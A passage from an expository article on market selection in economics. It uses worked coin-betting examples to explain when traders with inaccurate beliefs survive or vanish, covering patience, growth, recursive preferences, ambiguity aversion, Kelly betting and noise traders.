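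The winner within the unskilled group is whoever happened to believe in the frequency that the draws eventually approach. Massari calls this trader lucky because any particular unskilled trader had no chance of being right, although it was almost certain that someone would be. Prices still become accurate because each new ball changes the urn's composition less as the urn fills, so the true chance of red settles at the frequency the lucky trader had believed in all along.

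This result requires infinitely many beliefs and a process whose long-run frequency is itself random. With finitely many unskilled traders, the best of them would almost certainly be slightly wrong, and the skilled traders would eventually win. In an early draft, *Market Selection in Large Economies... Its just a matter of Luck!*, Massari (2014) defends the continuum as an approximation to a market that hasn't lasted long enough to separate similar strategies. That seems reasonable for moderate periods. The frequency of heads in 2,500 tosses of a fair coin is typically about one percentage point away from 50%, so a market of that length can barely separate beliefs one point apart.

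### When two traders are equally wrong

Eva believes 40% and Dora believes 60%, so they are equally wrong about a fair coin. If they are alone in the market, each head multiplies Dora's wealth relative to Eva's by 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5. Starting from equal wealth,

ln( Dora's wealth / Eva's wealth ) = ( heads − tails ) · 0.405

The number of heads minus the number of tails is a random walk that goes up or down by one with equal probability on each toss, and it typically wanders farther from zero as the tosses continue. When there have been ten more heads than tails, Dora owns 98.3% of the wealth, and a heads ticket costs 59.7 cents. When there have been ten more tails than heads, Eva owns 98.3%, and the ticket costs 40.3 cents. The chance that one of them owns at least 98.3% is about 37% after 100 tosses and 93% after 10,000.

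Neither trader wins for good. A random walk of this kind returns to zero infinitely often and goes arbitrarily far in both directions, so each trader keeps coming arbitrarily close to owning everything and then losing it. The price keeps moving between 40 and 60 cents and spends less and less of its time near 50. One trader can stay ahead for a very long time. The coin-tossing Parisians in Alchian's example follow the same random walk, and for some of them the lead still hasn't changed after a thousand years.

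Blume and Easley say in their draft that the fraction of time in which Dora owns nearly everything settles at some positive number, but in this example it never settles. By the arcsine law, a standard result about coin tossing, one side often leads for almost all of a long series of tosses, however long the series gets.

An exact tie is a special case, but a near tie looks the same for a long time. If Eva believed 41%, she would be slightly more accurate than Dora and would eventually own everything. But her expected lead would take about 9,500 tosses to grow as large as the typical swing due to luck.

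With three possible states, several tied traders can keep prices moving within an area. Blume and Easley plot an example with three equally patient traders whose beliefs differ but have the same relative entropy, 0.18. Prices wander inside the triangle formed by the three beliefs. If the beliefs lie close together on one side of the truth, the truth is outside the triangle, and even the long-run average of prices is far from correct. If one trader were slightly more accurate than the others, prices would settle at that trader's belief.

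Traders below the highest survival index vanish, so having the highest index is necessary for survival. When beliefs are fixed, it is also sufficient if traders are equally patient, as Eva and Dora are, but it may not be if their patience differs. Suppose Ann rejoins them with a discount factor about 2% lower than theirs, which exactly offsets her better forecasts, so that all three have the same index. Ann still falls behind Dora when heads are ahead and behind Eva when tails are ahead. If the three started with equal consumption, Ann has less than 2% of the total when either side leads by 20. Her share returns to a third whenever heads and tails are level, which happens infinitely often but in a fraction of periods that shrinks to zero.

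With more states, Ann needs several counts to be close to their expected values at once. For three states, this requires a two-dimensional random walk to return to its starting point, which it does infinitely often. For four states, the walk is three-dimensional and returns only finitely many times, so an accurate trader surrounded by tied rivals who err in different directions vanishes, despite having the highest possible index.

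### Comparing a trader with the whole market

The tie between Eva and Dora also explains why comparing a trader with one rival at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose Hugo copies whichever of the two is richer and forecasts 50% when they are equally rich. He vanishes, even though his forecast is never less accurate than either of theirs and is exactly right whenever they are equally rich.

Hugo falls further behind on the toss after each tie between Dora and Eva. If that toss lands heads, to which Dora gave a 60% chance and Hugo only 50%, he loses a sixth of his wealth relative to hers. He then copies her and keeps pace with her until she and Eva are level again, by which time he has lost a sixth relative to both. Ties keep recurring, about 80 times on average in 10,000 tosses, and 80 such losses leave Hugo with less than a millionth of what each of the others has.

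Massari proves this for beliefs of one-third and two-thirds, where the loss is a quarter each time. Neither rival alone ruins Hugo, because while Eva has a long lead he bets like her and can be much richer than Dora, and the reverse happens while Dora leads. Sandroni's test shows no difference because it averages the losses per period, and the gap between Hugo and the leader grows only with the square root of time. Blume and Easley's 2006 condition implies that Hugo comes to own everything, but Massari had already refuted that condition in 2013 with a different counterexample.

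Massari's own condition gives the right answer because it compares Hugo with the market as a whole. The previous section described one form of it, which uses an average of everyone's probabilities. With equal patience, an equivalent form is that trader i vanishes if and only if

pᵢ(h) / ( highest probability any trader gave to h ) → 0

where h is the history so far. The trader with the highest probability can change from one date to the next. The condition needs the same assumptions as the general theorem, including a finite number of traders.

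A trader who copies the price is safer than one who copies the leader. Someone who always takes the current price as the probability never thinks a ticket is mispriced, so under logarithmic utility the rule for wealth shares implies that this trader's share stays constant. Massari finds that with other attitudes to risk the share can change, assuming that the lead among the other traders keeps changing, everyone has the same γ, and total consumption is constant. When γ is above 1, the others save less because they expect to profit from mispriced tickets, and the price copier comes to own everything. When γ is below 1, they save more and the copier vanishes.

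Attitudes to risk also affect how prices respond to evidence, since prices follow Bayes's theorem exactly only when traders have logarithmic utility. *Price Probabilities* (Massari, 2020) proves that as long as one trader has correct beliefs, prices under other attitudes to risk still perform as well as Bayes's theorem, measured by the probability they assign to what happens.

### Traders who partly trust the price

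Most people who pay attention to prices probably don't abandon their own opinions completely. Dindo and Massari (2019), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Dynamic Economies*, study traders who mix the two:

belief = ( 1 − α ) · market consensus + α · own view

Each trader's own view and α stay fixed. With logarithmic utility and constant total consumption, the consensus is the price, and the rule then produces the same bets as the strategy described in the previous section, staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount.

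In the main example, the coin is fair, Eva's belief is 40% and Ben's is 70%. Without mixing, Ben's share of the wealth goes to zero and the price goes to 40 cents. Now suppose each trader gives their own view a weight of 0.2 and the price a weight of 0.8. If Eva owns nearly everything, the price is about 40 cents and Ben's mixed belief is 0.8 · 40% + 0.2 · 70% = 46%. This is more accurate than Eva's 40%, so Ben gains on her. If Ben owns nearly everything, the price is about 70 cents and Eva's mixed belief is 64%, which is more accurate than Ben's 70%, so she gains on him and neither can take over the market.

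The balance point is where both traders are equally wrong. This happens at a price of 48.75 cents, when Eva believes 47%, Ben believes 53%, and Eva holds about 71% of the wealth. If her share is larger than that, it tends to fall, and if it is smaller, it tends to rise. The price therefore stays near 48.75 cents, much closer to the truth than either trader's belief. Blume and Easley had found that the market can't predict better than its most accurate trader when beliefs are fixed, but Dindo and Massari show that it can if traders take the price into account when forming their beliefs.

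Both traders have to learn from the price. If Ben gives his own view a weight of 0.9, he believes 67% when the price is 40 cents, so he can't catch up with Eva and vanishes. To survive in this example, he must give his own view a weight below two-thirds. If Eva ignores the price and Ben gives his own view a weight of 0.2, both survive, but the price is no more accurate in the long run than Eva's fixed 40%. This follows from a general result that no trader's average accuracy exceeds that of the consensus, and every survivor matches it. The traders must also err in different directions, because no mixture of 60% and 70% is closer to a fair coin's 50% than 60% is.

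If the truth lies between the traders' own views, the consensus becomes almost perfectly accurate as they give those views less and less weight, whatever anyone else in the market believes. Dindo and Massari call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Convergence is slow, because traders who almost agree make small bets. If Eva and Ben start equally rich and each gives their own view a weight of 0.001, the price starts at 55 cents and takes roughly 8,000 tosses to get halfway to 50 cents.

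The theorem assumes equal patience, bounded resources and states that are independent from one period to the next. For utilities other than logarithmic, it also uses a version of the consensus that traders couldn't calculate without knowing everyone's tastes and consumption. If they use prices instead, the result depends on how cautious they are. Other things equal, more cautious traders produce more accurate prices, and weaker conditions are enough for the market to be more accurate than its most accurate trader.

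## Unequal patience, economic growth and attitudes to risk

So far, most of the traders have been equally patient. Suppose now that Ann, who knows the coin is fair, has a discount factor of 0.95, while Dora, who thinks it lands heads 60% of the time, has one of 0.97. Total consumption is fixed, and they can bet on every toss. Their survival indices (the log of the discount factor minus relative entropy) are

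Ann: ln(0.95) − 0 = −0.0513

Dora: ln(0.97) − 0.0204 = −0.0509

Dora's index is higher, so Ann vanishes, and a heads ticket ends up costing 60% of the combined price of the two tickets. In the previous section, prices came to reflect a wrong belief because nobody in the market knew the truth. Here Ann knows the truth, but prices still move away from her forecast. Blume and Easley point out that when discount factors differ, prices need not converge to the most accurate belief in the market.

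For example, two traders, Dora and Ann, have logarithmic utility, and before each toss Dora saves 97% of her wealth while Ann saves 95%. This difference multiplies the ratio of Dora's wealth to Ann's by 1.021 each time. Over one head and one tail, Dora's bets still reduce the ratio by 4%, but her extra saving raises it by about 4.3%, so overall it rises by less than 0.1%.

The margin is so small that luck can outweigh it for a very long time. If the two women start equally rich, Ann still has about a 42% chance of being ahead after 10,000 tosses, and about a 16% chance after 230,000.

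Patience can make up only for small errors. Ann's discount factor is 0.95, so Dora needs one above about 0.9696 to make up for her error. Ben, who believes 70%, loses 0.087 per toss, so he would vanish even with a discount factor of almost 1. The most extreme belief that patience could offset in this market is about 65.6%.

The length of a period also matters, because the effect of impatience grows with time, while betting losses grow with the number of bets. If 0.95 and 0.97 are yearly discount factors and there are 250 tosses a year, Dora gains 0.021 a year from saving and loses 5.1 from betting. Patience therefore helps most when traders disagree about something that can only be learned slowly, such as the average growth rate of the economy.

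### Growth and the survival index

The theorem that attitudes to risk don't affect survival assumed a ceiling on total consumption. Suppose instead that the total grows at a steady rate g per period, whatever the coin does. Each trader has one of the utility functions described earlier, in which the number γ measures caution and marginal utility equals consumption to the power −γ. If a trader's consumption keeps pace with the economy, their marginal utility falls at a rate of γ · g per period. Putting this into the planner's equation gives a new index:

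index = ln β − relative entropy − γ · g

The trader with the highest index dominates. Blume and Easley derive this for steady growth, using a slightly different form of the index that ranks traders the same way. Yan (2008) gives a related result for an economy whose output fluctuates randomly around its trend. According to Dindo's *Survival in Speculative Markets* (2019), traders with a low γ have an advantage in Yan's model when the economy grows, because they save more.

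If Ann and Dora again have the same discount factor, but Ann has γ = 3 and Dora has γ = 2, Ann's higher γ lowers her index by g relative to Dora's. Her more accurate beliefs raise it by 0.0204, so she wins only if g is below about 2% per period.

| Growth per period | Who dominates | Rate at which the other's share shrinks | Periods for that share to fall by a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Ann | 1.02% | 451 |
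| 1% | Ann | 0.52% | 885 |
| 2% | Ann | 0.02% | about 22,000 |
| 3% | Dora | 0.32% | 1,441 |
| 4% | Dora | 0.65% | 705 |

Ann loses because γ also determines how willing people are to shift consumption over time, not because she is too timid to bet. Someone with a high γ dislikes being poor now and rich later, so in a growing economy they want to spend some of their future income early. Blume and Easley point out that the same analysis applies to an economy with no uncertainty, so calling γ "risk aversion" is misleading here.

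To see this, suppose that there is no coin, the economy grows by 3% a period, both discount factors are 0.95, and Dora owns nearly everything. She is content to consume the growing total only if the interest rate is about 11.1%, made up of 5.1% for her impatience and 2 × 3% for growth. At that rate, Ann chooses consumption growth of (11.1% − 5.1%)/3, or 2% a period, so her share shrinks by 1% a period. When they also bet on the coin, Ann's winnings add 0.68 percentage points to her growth, so her share shrinks by only 0.32% a period, as shown in the table.

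In a shrinking economy, the trader with the higher γ has the advantage because they save more. If everyone has the same γ, the growth term cancels in comparisons between traders, and the more accurate forecaster wins at any growth rate. So within this family of utility functions, growth helps inaccurate forecasters survive only if their γ differs from that of accurate ones.

Habits can change the effect of γ. In *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, Muraviev (2012) studied traders who compare their consumption with a standard of living that follows the economy's past output. The growth term in their index uses γ − b(γ − 1) instead of γ, where b is the strength of the habit. With γ = 3 and b = 0.5, a trader fares as if γ were 2, because a rising standard of living makes future consumption feel more necessary. The trader with the strongest habit therefore survives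 when γ is above 1, and the trader with the weakest habit survives when γ is below 1.

Muraviev's traders also estimate the economy's growth from its output and a public signal. If they differ only in their beliefs about average growth, the most accurate one wins. If they differ in how much they trust the signal, a trader who wrongly dismisses a useful signal as noise can survive while one who greatly overrates it dies out.

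### When survival and influence on prices come apart

With the utility functions used so far, a trader's relative risk aversion is the same at every level of consumption. With other functions, it can rise or fall as the trader gets richer. In a working paper later published as *Market selection*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues proved that accurate forecasters win if either total consumption or relative risk aversion has an upper limit, and that no substantially broader class of models guarantees this result. The part about risk aversion applies to traders who share a utility function, so it doesn't contradict the example with γ = 3 and γ = 2.

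Each extra percentage point of difference in consumption changes the ratio of marginal utilities by an amount that depends on relative risk aversion. If that number never exceeds Γ, then

ln( Ann's consumption / Dora's consumption ) ≥ ( gap in log marginal utility ) / Γ

The gap grows by an average of 0.0204 per toss, as before, so the ratio of consumption must grow without limit.

If risk aversion can rise without limit, Dora may survive. Suppose both women have exponential utility, for which relative risk aversion is proportional to consumption. Total consumption starts at 100 units and grows by 2% per toss. Each woman starts with 50 units, where her relative risk aversion is 2. Dora's errors then make her fall further behind Ann by a fixed number of units per toss, not by a fixed percentage. After 50 tosses with 25 heads, she consumes 25.5 units less than Ann and the total is 272, so her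 share is about 45%. After 300 tosses, she is 153 units behind, but the total is about 40,000, so her share is back to 49.8%.

Dora also permanently affects the price in this economy. With exponential utility and the same risk aversion at each level of consumption, the price of a heads ticket depends on the geometric average of the two beliefs and not on who is richer. It stays at 55.05 cents, although Ann knows the right price is 50. If Dora is replaced by Finn, who estimates the chance of heads from past tosses, he also survives with about half of the consumption. But his forecast converges to 50%, and the price to 50 cents, so he has no lasting effect on it.

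A trader can also affect some prices while owning almost nothing. Suppose again that utility is logarithmic, total consumption is fixed and the traders are equally patient, and that Dora has only 1% of the wealth. A ticket on the next toss costs 50.1 cents, compared with 50 cents without her. But Dora thinks a run of 25 heads is 95 times as likely as Ann does, so a ticket that pays only if the next 25 tosses all land heads costs nearly twice what it would without Dora. For a run of 50 heads, the ticket costs 92 times as much. As Dora gets poorer, her effect on the price of any given run shrinks, but she always has a large effect on the price of a long enough run.

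Kogan and colleagues conclude that a trader's effect on prices depends on how much consumption shares fluctuate, not on how large they are. In the last example, Dora's share is 1% today but would be 49% after 25 heads in a row. Tickets that pay out in that future are expensive because Dora has already claimed much of the consumption available then. If betting didn't change Ann's share, a ticket's price would depend only on Ann's beliefs and the total supply. The size of the effect also depends on risk aversion. In the exponential example, the fluctuations become tiny as a fraction of the total, but risk aversion rises as fast as they shrink, so the price stays wrong.

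Distant payoffs are especially important when people consume only once, at the final date. Muraviev notes that *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan and colleagues, 2006) assumes this. Every asset's value then comes from what it will pay at that date. A trader's current wealth is a poor guide to their influence on prices, because much of an asset's value may come from futures in which that trader would be rich.

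### Separating risk from timing

Standard utility functions use one parameter, γ, for both a trader's aversion to risk and the trader's reluctance to shift consumption over time. Epstein–Zin preferences, which the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed in 1989, keep γ for risk aversion and use a separate parameter, the intertemporal elasticity of substitution (IES), for willingness to shift consumption over time. The IES is the number of percentage points by which a person's planned consumption growth rises when the interest rate rises by one point. In standard utility functions, it always equals 1/γ.

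Recursive preferences are common in research on asset prices because they fit the returns on real assets better. *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (Borovička, 2020) showed that a trader with these preferences and less accurate beliefs can survive or dominate, even if markets are complete and both traders have the same tastes. The traders in the model disagree about how fast output grows on average, and neither ever changes their mind.

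QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture on Borovička's paper, gives formulas for what happens when one trader has almost no wealth. Suppose Ann is right about output growth and owns nearly everything, so prices reflect her beliefs. Ivy overestimates growth by half a percentage point per period. Growth has a standard deviation of 2%, and both traders have a risk aversion of 5.

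Ivy borrows to hold 3.5 times her wealth in shares of the economy's output. These shares pay a risk premium, so her extra holding adds 0.5 percentage points per period to her growth relative to Ann's. The portfolio's volatility reduces that advantage by 0.225 points. Volatility slows the growth of wealth, just as losing half and then gaining half leaves a person with 75% of the original amount.

Ivy also expects high returns, and the IES determines how they affect her saving. She saves more if it is above 1, because each dollar saved seems to buy more future consumption, and less if it is below 1, because she feels richer and spends more now. The table shows the combined effect in percentage points per period.

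| IES | Risk premium | Volatility | Saving | Ivy's growth relative to Ann's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (standard utility) | +0.500 | −0.225 | −0.900 | −0.625 |
| 0.5 | +0.500 | −0.225 | −0.563 | −0.288 |
| 1 | +0.500 | −0.225 | 0 | +0.275 |
| 1.5 | +0.500 | −0.225 | +0.563 | +0.838 |

The first row reproduces the classical result. Ivy's relative entropy is 0.03125 per period, and dividing it by her risk aversion of 5 gives exactly 0.625%. Under standard utility, the three effects always add up to a loss that depends on accuracy, so earlier researchers could prove their theorems without examining each effect separately.

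Ivy survives if she recovers whenever she is nearly broke, and the same is true of Ann. When Ann is nearly broke and the IES is 1.5, Ivy's optimism makes shares so expensive that their true risk premium is negative. Ann shorts shares worth 1.5 times her wealth, and her wealth grows by 0.79 points more per period than Ivy's. Each trader therefore recovers when she is poor, so both survive.

Other levels of risk aversion lead to different outcomes. QuantEcon finds that with an IES of about 1.5 and the same error:

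- below 0.39, either trader may come to dominate, depending on luck;
- from 0.39 to 1.47, Ann dominates;
- from 1.47 to 10.7, both survive;
- above 10.7, Ivy dominates, although she is wrong.

Borovička (2013), in a working paper with the same title, explains the two extremes. Traders with very low risk aversion make large bets, and whoever falls behind chooses such a volatile portfolio that further heavy losses become likely. Traders with very high risk aversion hold similar portfolios, so they lose little on mistaken bets. But they demand a large risk premium, and an optimist earns more of it because she holds more shares, an advantage that a pessimist lacks.

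QuantEcon adds a general rule to Borovička's results. Both traders can survive only if risk aversion is greater than 1/IES, and the winner can depend on luck only if risk aversion is less than 1/IES. When the two are equal, as in standard utility, the more accurate trader wins. An IES above 1 helps traders with inaccurate beliefs survive, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for their survival.

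The lecture also maps outcomes for risk aversion up to 6 and values of 1/IES up to 2. If the mistaken trader overestimates growth by 0.2 points, both traders survive in 44% of the map, the accurate trader wins in 32% and the mistaken trader wins in 17%. In the rest, either can win. If the mistaken trader underestimates growth by 0.5 points, both survive in only 17% of the map, and the accurate trader wins in 76%. These percentages depend on where the map ends and give equal weight to every combination of tastes, so they aren't probabilities.

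Very large errors don't necessarily ruin a trader. As the mistaken belief becomes more extreme relative to the volatility of output, the condition for both to survive becomes

IES > 1 + 1/γ

With a risk aversion of 5, this means an IES above 1.2. The same condition applies if output isn't risky and the traders bet on something that doesn't affect it, such as a coin toss. The poorer trader then has no risk premium to earn and can survive only by saving more. In the 2013 paper, Borovička calls this outsaving extinction. A mistaken trader near ruin thinks prices are badly wrong, so they expect enormous profits and consume very little while waiting for them.

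Borovička argues that coexistence occurs at the values of risk aversion and IES that many asset-pricing models use. Economists choose those values partly because they make the models reproduce observed returns. That fit is weaker evidence for the values than measurements of how individual traders save. The result also requires Ivy to stay optimistic forever. If she learned the true growth rate, her survival would no longer show that a trader with inaccurate beliefs can survive.

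### Acting as if one believed something else

Dindo found similar outcomes in a model with discrete periods, using a method that also works for more than two traders. He describes each trader's choices as if the trader had logarithmic utility, with an "effective" discount factor for the saving decision and "effective" beliefs for the bets. Survival depends on these effective values. For someone with risk aversion γ who faces the same opportunities every period, the effective beliefs satisfy

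share of savings spent on state s ∝ p(s)^(1/γ) · q(s)^(1 − 1/γ)

where p(s) is the trader's own probability and q(s) is the price. When γ is above 1, the effective belief lies between the trader's own belief and the price, so even a trader who knows the truth can bet as if she didn't.

For example, suppose the IES is 1, so that traders with the same discount factor save the same fraction of their wealth. Everyone has a risk aversion of 5, and the economy grows 10% more after heads than after tails. The coin is fair, so the most successful strategy in the long run is to spend half of one's savings on each side. Ann knows the coin is fair, but she also wants protection against tails, when everyone is poorer. If she owns nearly everything, she spends only 40.6% of her savings on heads. The table shows what happens when she shares the market with Dora, who believes the chance of heads is 60%,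 or with Ben, who believes it is 70%.

| Ann's rival | Who owns nearly everything | Ann spends on heads | Rival spends on heads | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | Ann | 40.6% | 42.6% | Dora |
| Dora | Dora | 48.6% | 50.6% | Dora |
| Ben | Ann | 40.6% | 44.7% | Ben |
| Ben | Ben | 57.4% | 61.4% | Ann |

Dora's optimism offsets her caution, so she bets more accurately than Ann in both situations and drives Ann out. Ben's larger error makes him overshoot when he is rich, so Ann gains on him and both survive. In Dindo's examples too, moderate optimism can let a mistaken trader dominate, while strong optimism leads to coexistence. If traders' risk aversion is below 1 and the mistaken trader is a pessimist, luck can decide which of them wins.

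With standard utility, the IES would be 0.2 instead of 1, and differences in saving would exactly offset these differences in betting. Ann would then win against either rival. Dindo shows that a slight change in one trader's preferences that separates the IES from 1/γ can allow both traders to survive.

He also reports a study by Easley and Yang (2015), in which an investor with Epstein–Zin preferences competes with a loss-averse investor, who feels a loss more strongly than an equal gain. The loss-averse investor's portfolio is further than his rival's from the one that makes wealth grow fastest, so he vanishes unless he saves more than his rival.

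### Traders who plan for the worst

All of these traders assign a single probability to each event. Many people don't, as Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 with experiments where some subjects preferred bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a model of this preference, called ambiguity aversion. In their model, a person has a set of possible probabilities and judges every plan by the one that makes it look worst.

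Suppose Jack thinks the chance of heads could be anything from 40% to 60%. He judges a bet on heads as if the chance of heads were 40%, and a bet on tails as if it were 60%. At a price of 50 cents, neither bet appeals to him. If total consumption doesn't depend on the coin and his income is safe, he doesn't trade with Ann. He keeps his income and so survives, while the price stays at Ann's 50 cents.

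Condie (2008) proved, as Blume and Easley report in their survey, that ambiguity-averse traders can survive alongside accurate ones but don't affect prices when there is no aggregate risk, that is, when the total amount to consume is certain. With aggregate risk, they vanish if the true probability lies strictly inside the set of probabilities they consider.

Aggregate risk changes the outcome because someone has to bear it. Suppose that total consumption is 12 units after heads and 10 after tails, and that Ann and Jack are equally patient and have logarithmic utility. When Ann owns nearly everything, a heads ticket accounts for 45.5% of the combined price of the two tickets, because people need extra consumption less after heads. Jack would bet on heads at that price only if he believed the chance was above 45.5%, and he plans for 40%, so he still avoids all risk. He buys equal numbers of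 both tickets, which splits his savings exactly as a trader who believed 45.5% would split them. He therefore loses 0.0041 per toss to Ann, who earns the premium for bearing the risk, and the odds typically reach 1 to 100 after about 1,100 tosses.

If the total varied enough between heads and tails, Jack would accept some of the risk. He would then bet as if he believed 40%, and vanish for the same reason as any other trader with that belief. Blume and Easley conclude that this kind of ambiguity aversion can explain unusual prices only in the short run, or in markets where nobody who maximises expected utility has correct beliefs.

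Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2012), in *Survival with Ambiguity*, raised two objections to Condie's approach. First, his ambiguity-averse traders may lose because they know less, not because they dislike ambiguity, since they face a set of possible probabilities while their rivals know the correct one. Second, planning for the worst case is an extreme attitude, so the result is weak evidence about people with a milder dislike of unknown odds.

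In their own model, everyone has the same correct information. Before each toss, one of several coins is drawn at random. Everyone knows the possible coins and how often each is used, but nobody sees which one has been drawn, and no ticket's payoff depends directly on the draw. The ambiguity persists because a coin is drawn again before every toss. If the same coin were used forever, traders would eventually learn its bias.

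An ambiguity-averse trader calculates a plan's expected utility under each coin, applies a function φ to each result, and averages the transformed values. If φ is curved like a square root, coins under which the plan does badly count for more, which affects both betting and saving. Suppose two equally likely coins land heads 40% and 60% of the time, and the trader's plan is worth 100 under the first and 121 under the second. With the square root, the trader bets as if the first coin had a probability of 52.4%, so the effective chance of heads is 49.5% instead of 50%. The trader loses about 0.00005 per toss from these distorted bets. But extra caution about the future also makes the trader save as if the discount factor were 0.23% higher, and the resulting gain of about 0.0023 per toss more than makes up for the loss.

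Not every φ has this effect. If φ is exponential, the effective discount factor stays the same, so the trader's bets are distorted with no extra saving to compensate. A trader with correct beliefs survives in the long run only if the tendency to save more is strong enough when consumption is low.

The published version, *Survival with ambiguity* (Guerdjikova and Sciubba, 2015), gives a precise condition for an economy with large and persistent ambiguity. Absolute ambiguity aversion (−φ″/φ′) must fall as the trader becomes better off, and prudence towards ambiguity (−φ‴/φ″) must be more than twice the aversion. A square-root φ meets the condition because its prudence is three times its aversion. A logarithmic φ just fails because its prudence is exactly twice its aversion, and an exponential φ fails because the two are equal.

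Traders who meet the condition almost surely survive alongside expected-utility maximisers with correct beliefs. With aggregate risk, they drive those rivals out and determine prices in the long run, the opposite of what happens to Condie's traders. If traders' absolute ambiguity aversion is constant or rises as they become better off, then, like Condie's traders, they survive only when there is no aggregate risk, and in that case they have no effect on long-run prices.

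## Traders who follow fixed betting or investment rules

The traders discussed so far choose how much to save and how to bet as parts of a single plan, but many people and institutions don't. A gambler might always stake a tenth of her money and never spend any, and a fund might pay out the same percentage every year, however good it thinks its investments are. When saving doesn't respond to beliefs, wealth goes to the trader whose bets make her money grow fastest, and she isn't always the most accurate forecaster.

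### Average wealth and typical wealth

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bookmaker always offers even odds. Before every toss, Kate stakes 20% of her wealth on heads, as the Kelly rule prescribes, since (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. Liam stakes half of his. On average, each toss multiplies Liam's wealth by

0.6 · 1.5 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 1.10

so his expected wealth grows by 10% per toss, compared with 4% for Kate. But the logarithm of his wealth changes by an average of

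0.6 · ln(1.5) + 0.4 · ln(0.5) = −0.034

while the logarithm of Kate's grows by 0.020. The table shows what happens to one dollar over 100 tosses. The typical figure assumes 60 heads.

| Share of wealth staked | Average wealth | Typical wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Kate) | $51 | $7.49 |
| 50% (Liam) | $13,781 | $0.03 |
| 100% | $83 million | nothing |

Liam has about a 24% chance of being ahead after 100 tosses and about a 2% chance after 1,000. Every bet is favourable, but repeatedly staking more than about 39% of his wealth shrinks his typical wealth, because recovering from a large loss takes an even larger percentage gain.

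Blume and Easley use this distinction to answer economists who infer from high average returns that mistaken traders will survive. They cite the statistician Leo Breiman, who showed in 1961 that maximising the expected logarithm of wealth gives the best chance of long-run survival. Firms face a similar conflict. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found in 1999 that firms that maximise the expected discounted value of their dividends almost surely fail in finite time, while some other policies give a firm a chance of lasting forever.

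### How noise traders can earn more on average

*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) showed that mistaken investors can earn higher average returns by making the market riskier for everyone.

In the model, two assets pay the same fixed dividend forever. Anyone can exchange a unit of the safe asset for a unit of consumption at any time, so its price is always 1. The other asset exists in a fixed quantity, so its price depends on demand. Investors buy assets when young and sell them all when old. Sophisticated investors know how likely each future price is. Noise traders in the same generation all overestimate the next price by the same amount, which varies randomly from one generation to the next.

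The two assets pay identical, certain dividends, but sophisticated investors won't necessarily keep both prices at 1. Someone who buys the second asset at 0.9 can't be sure of a profit, because they will have to sell it to the next generation of noise traders, who may be even more pessimistic. Sophisticated investors therefore take only limited positions, and the asset can stay cheap.

If m is the noise traders' average error and v is its variance, their average profit minus that of sophisticated investors is

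m − ( m² + v ) / K, with K = a · n · v / (1 + r)²

where a is investors' aversion to risk, n is the noise traders' share of the population and r is the dividend. The first m appears because optimists hold more of the risky asset and so collect more of the reward for bearing risk. The m² appears because their optimism also raises the price they pay. The v in the brackets reflects bad timing, since noise traders buy most when other noise traders are buying too. K measures how strongly the risk they create discourages others from betting against them.

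For example, suppose noise traders are half of the population, v is 0.01 and K is 0.25. The noise traders earn more than sophisticated investors if their average error is between 0.05 and 0.20. With an average error of 0.1 they earn 0.02 more per period, but with an average error of 0.3 they earn 0.1 less. Pessimistic noise traders always earn less.

De Long and colleagues qualified this result, noting that noise traders might have high expected wealth and still be almost certain to be poor, as Liam is. Their model can't show whether this happens, because each generation starts with new income and the number of noise traders never changes.

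They therefore added imitation. If a few new investors in each generation copy whichever strategy earned more, noise traders either take over or almost disappear, depending on their initial share. In the example with an error of 0.1, they tend to spread if they make up more than 40% of investors and decline otherwise. If dividends are also risky and imitation is slow enough, their average share never falls to zero. But their influence shrinks if new investors instead copy the strategy that gave people more satisfaction, which takes risk into account. These results concern how ideas spread, so they don't show that noise traders would keep their own money.

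### Overconfidence at fixed prices

*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models a market in which wealth accumulates but noise traders have no effect on prices. These traders misjudge how much returns vary. Those who underestimate this variation hold more risky assets than equally risk-averse rational investors and earn more on average. De Long and colleagues found that such traders can end up with a high share of total wealth with probability close to one, even though they take too much risk and consume more.

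The bookmaker's coin shows how overconfidence can help. Nora knows the chance of heads is 60%, and Owen thinks it is 80%. Both are cautious, with γ = 5, and they save the same fraction of their wealth. At even odds, Nora stakes 4.1% of her savings and Owen stakes 13.8%. Wealth grows fastest with a stake of 20%, so Owen's mistake partly offsets his caution. The logarithm of his wealth grows by 0.018 per toss from betting, compared with 0.007 for Nora, so he typically has a hundred times her wealth after about 420 tosses.

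If both had logarithmic utility, Nora would stake exactly 20% and Owen's mistake could only hurt him. In a draft of *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004) also find that the mistaken trader never survives when utility is logarithmic.

Blume and Easley object that traders who face fixed prices aren't trading with each other. Owen and Nora both profit because the bookmaker keeps selling them tickets worth 60 cents for 50 cents. If they can trade only with each other and still save the same fraction, the price lies between 60 and 80 cents, and Nora gains on Owen at every price in that range. Her advantage rises from about 0.005 per toss when she owns nearly everything to about 0.036 when he does, because his demand then makes heads expensive.

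The 1991 argument also assumes that mistaken traders stop affecting prices once they are poor, but as we have seen, they can keep affecting some prices. In an example from Kogan and colleagues, even the price of an ordinary stock changes. The stock pays between 0 and 1, and a bond always pays 1. If everyone has logarithmic utility and correct beliefs, the stock costs half as much as the bond. Now suppose a noise trader buys nearly everything the stock will pay in its very worst outcomes. This costs little, but it leaves the other traders with almost nothing in those outcomes, so they will pay a lot for anything that still pays then. The bond still pays 1 in those outcomes, while the stock pays almost nothing, so the stock's price falls to about a quarter of the bond's, however little wealth the noise trader has. Such price effects also change how a poor noise trader invests, which can make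 it hard to recover from losses.

### Can a group thrive if every member fails?

De Long and colleagues had another argument that noise traders would survive. They accepted that a randomly chosen noise trader's share of wealth would eventually fall, but expected a lucky few to become rich enough to raise the whole group's share.

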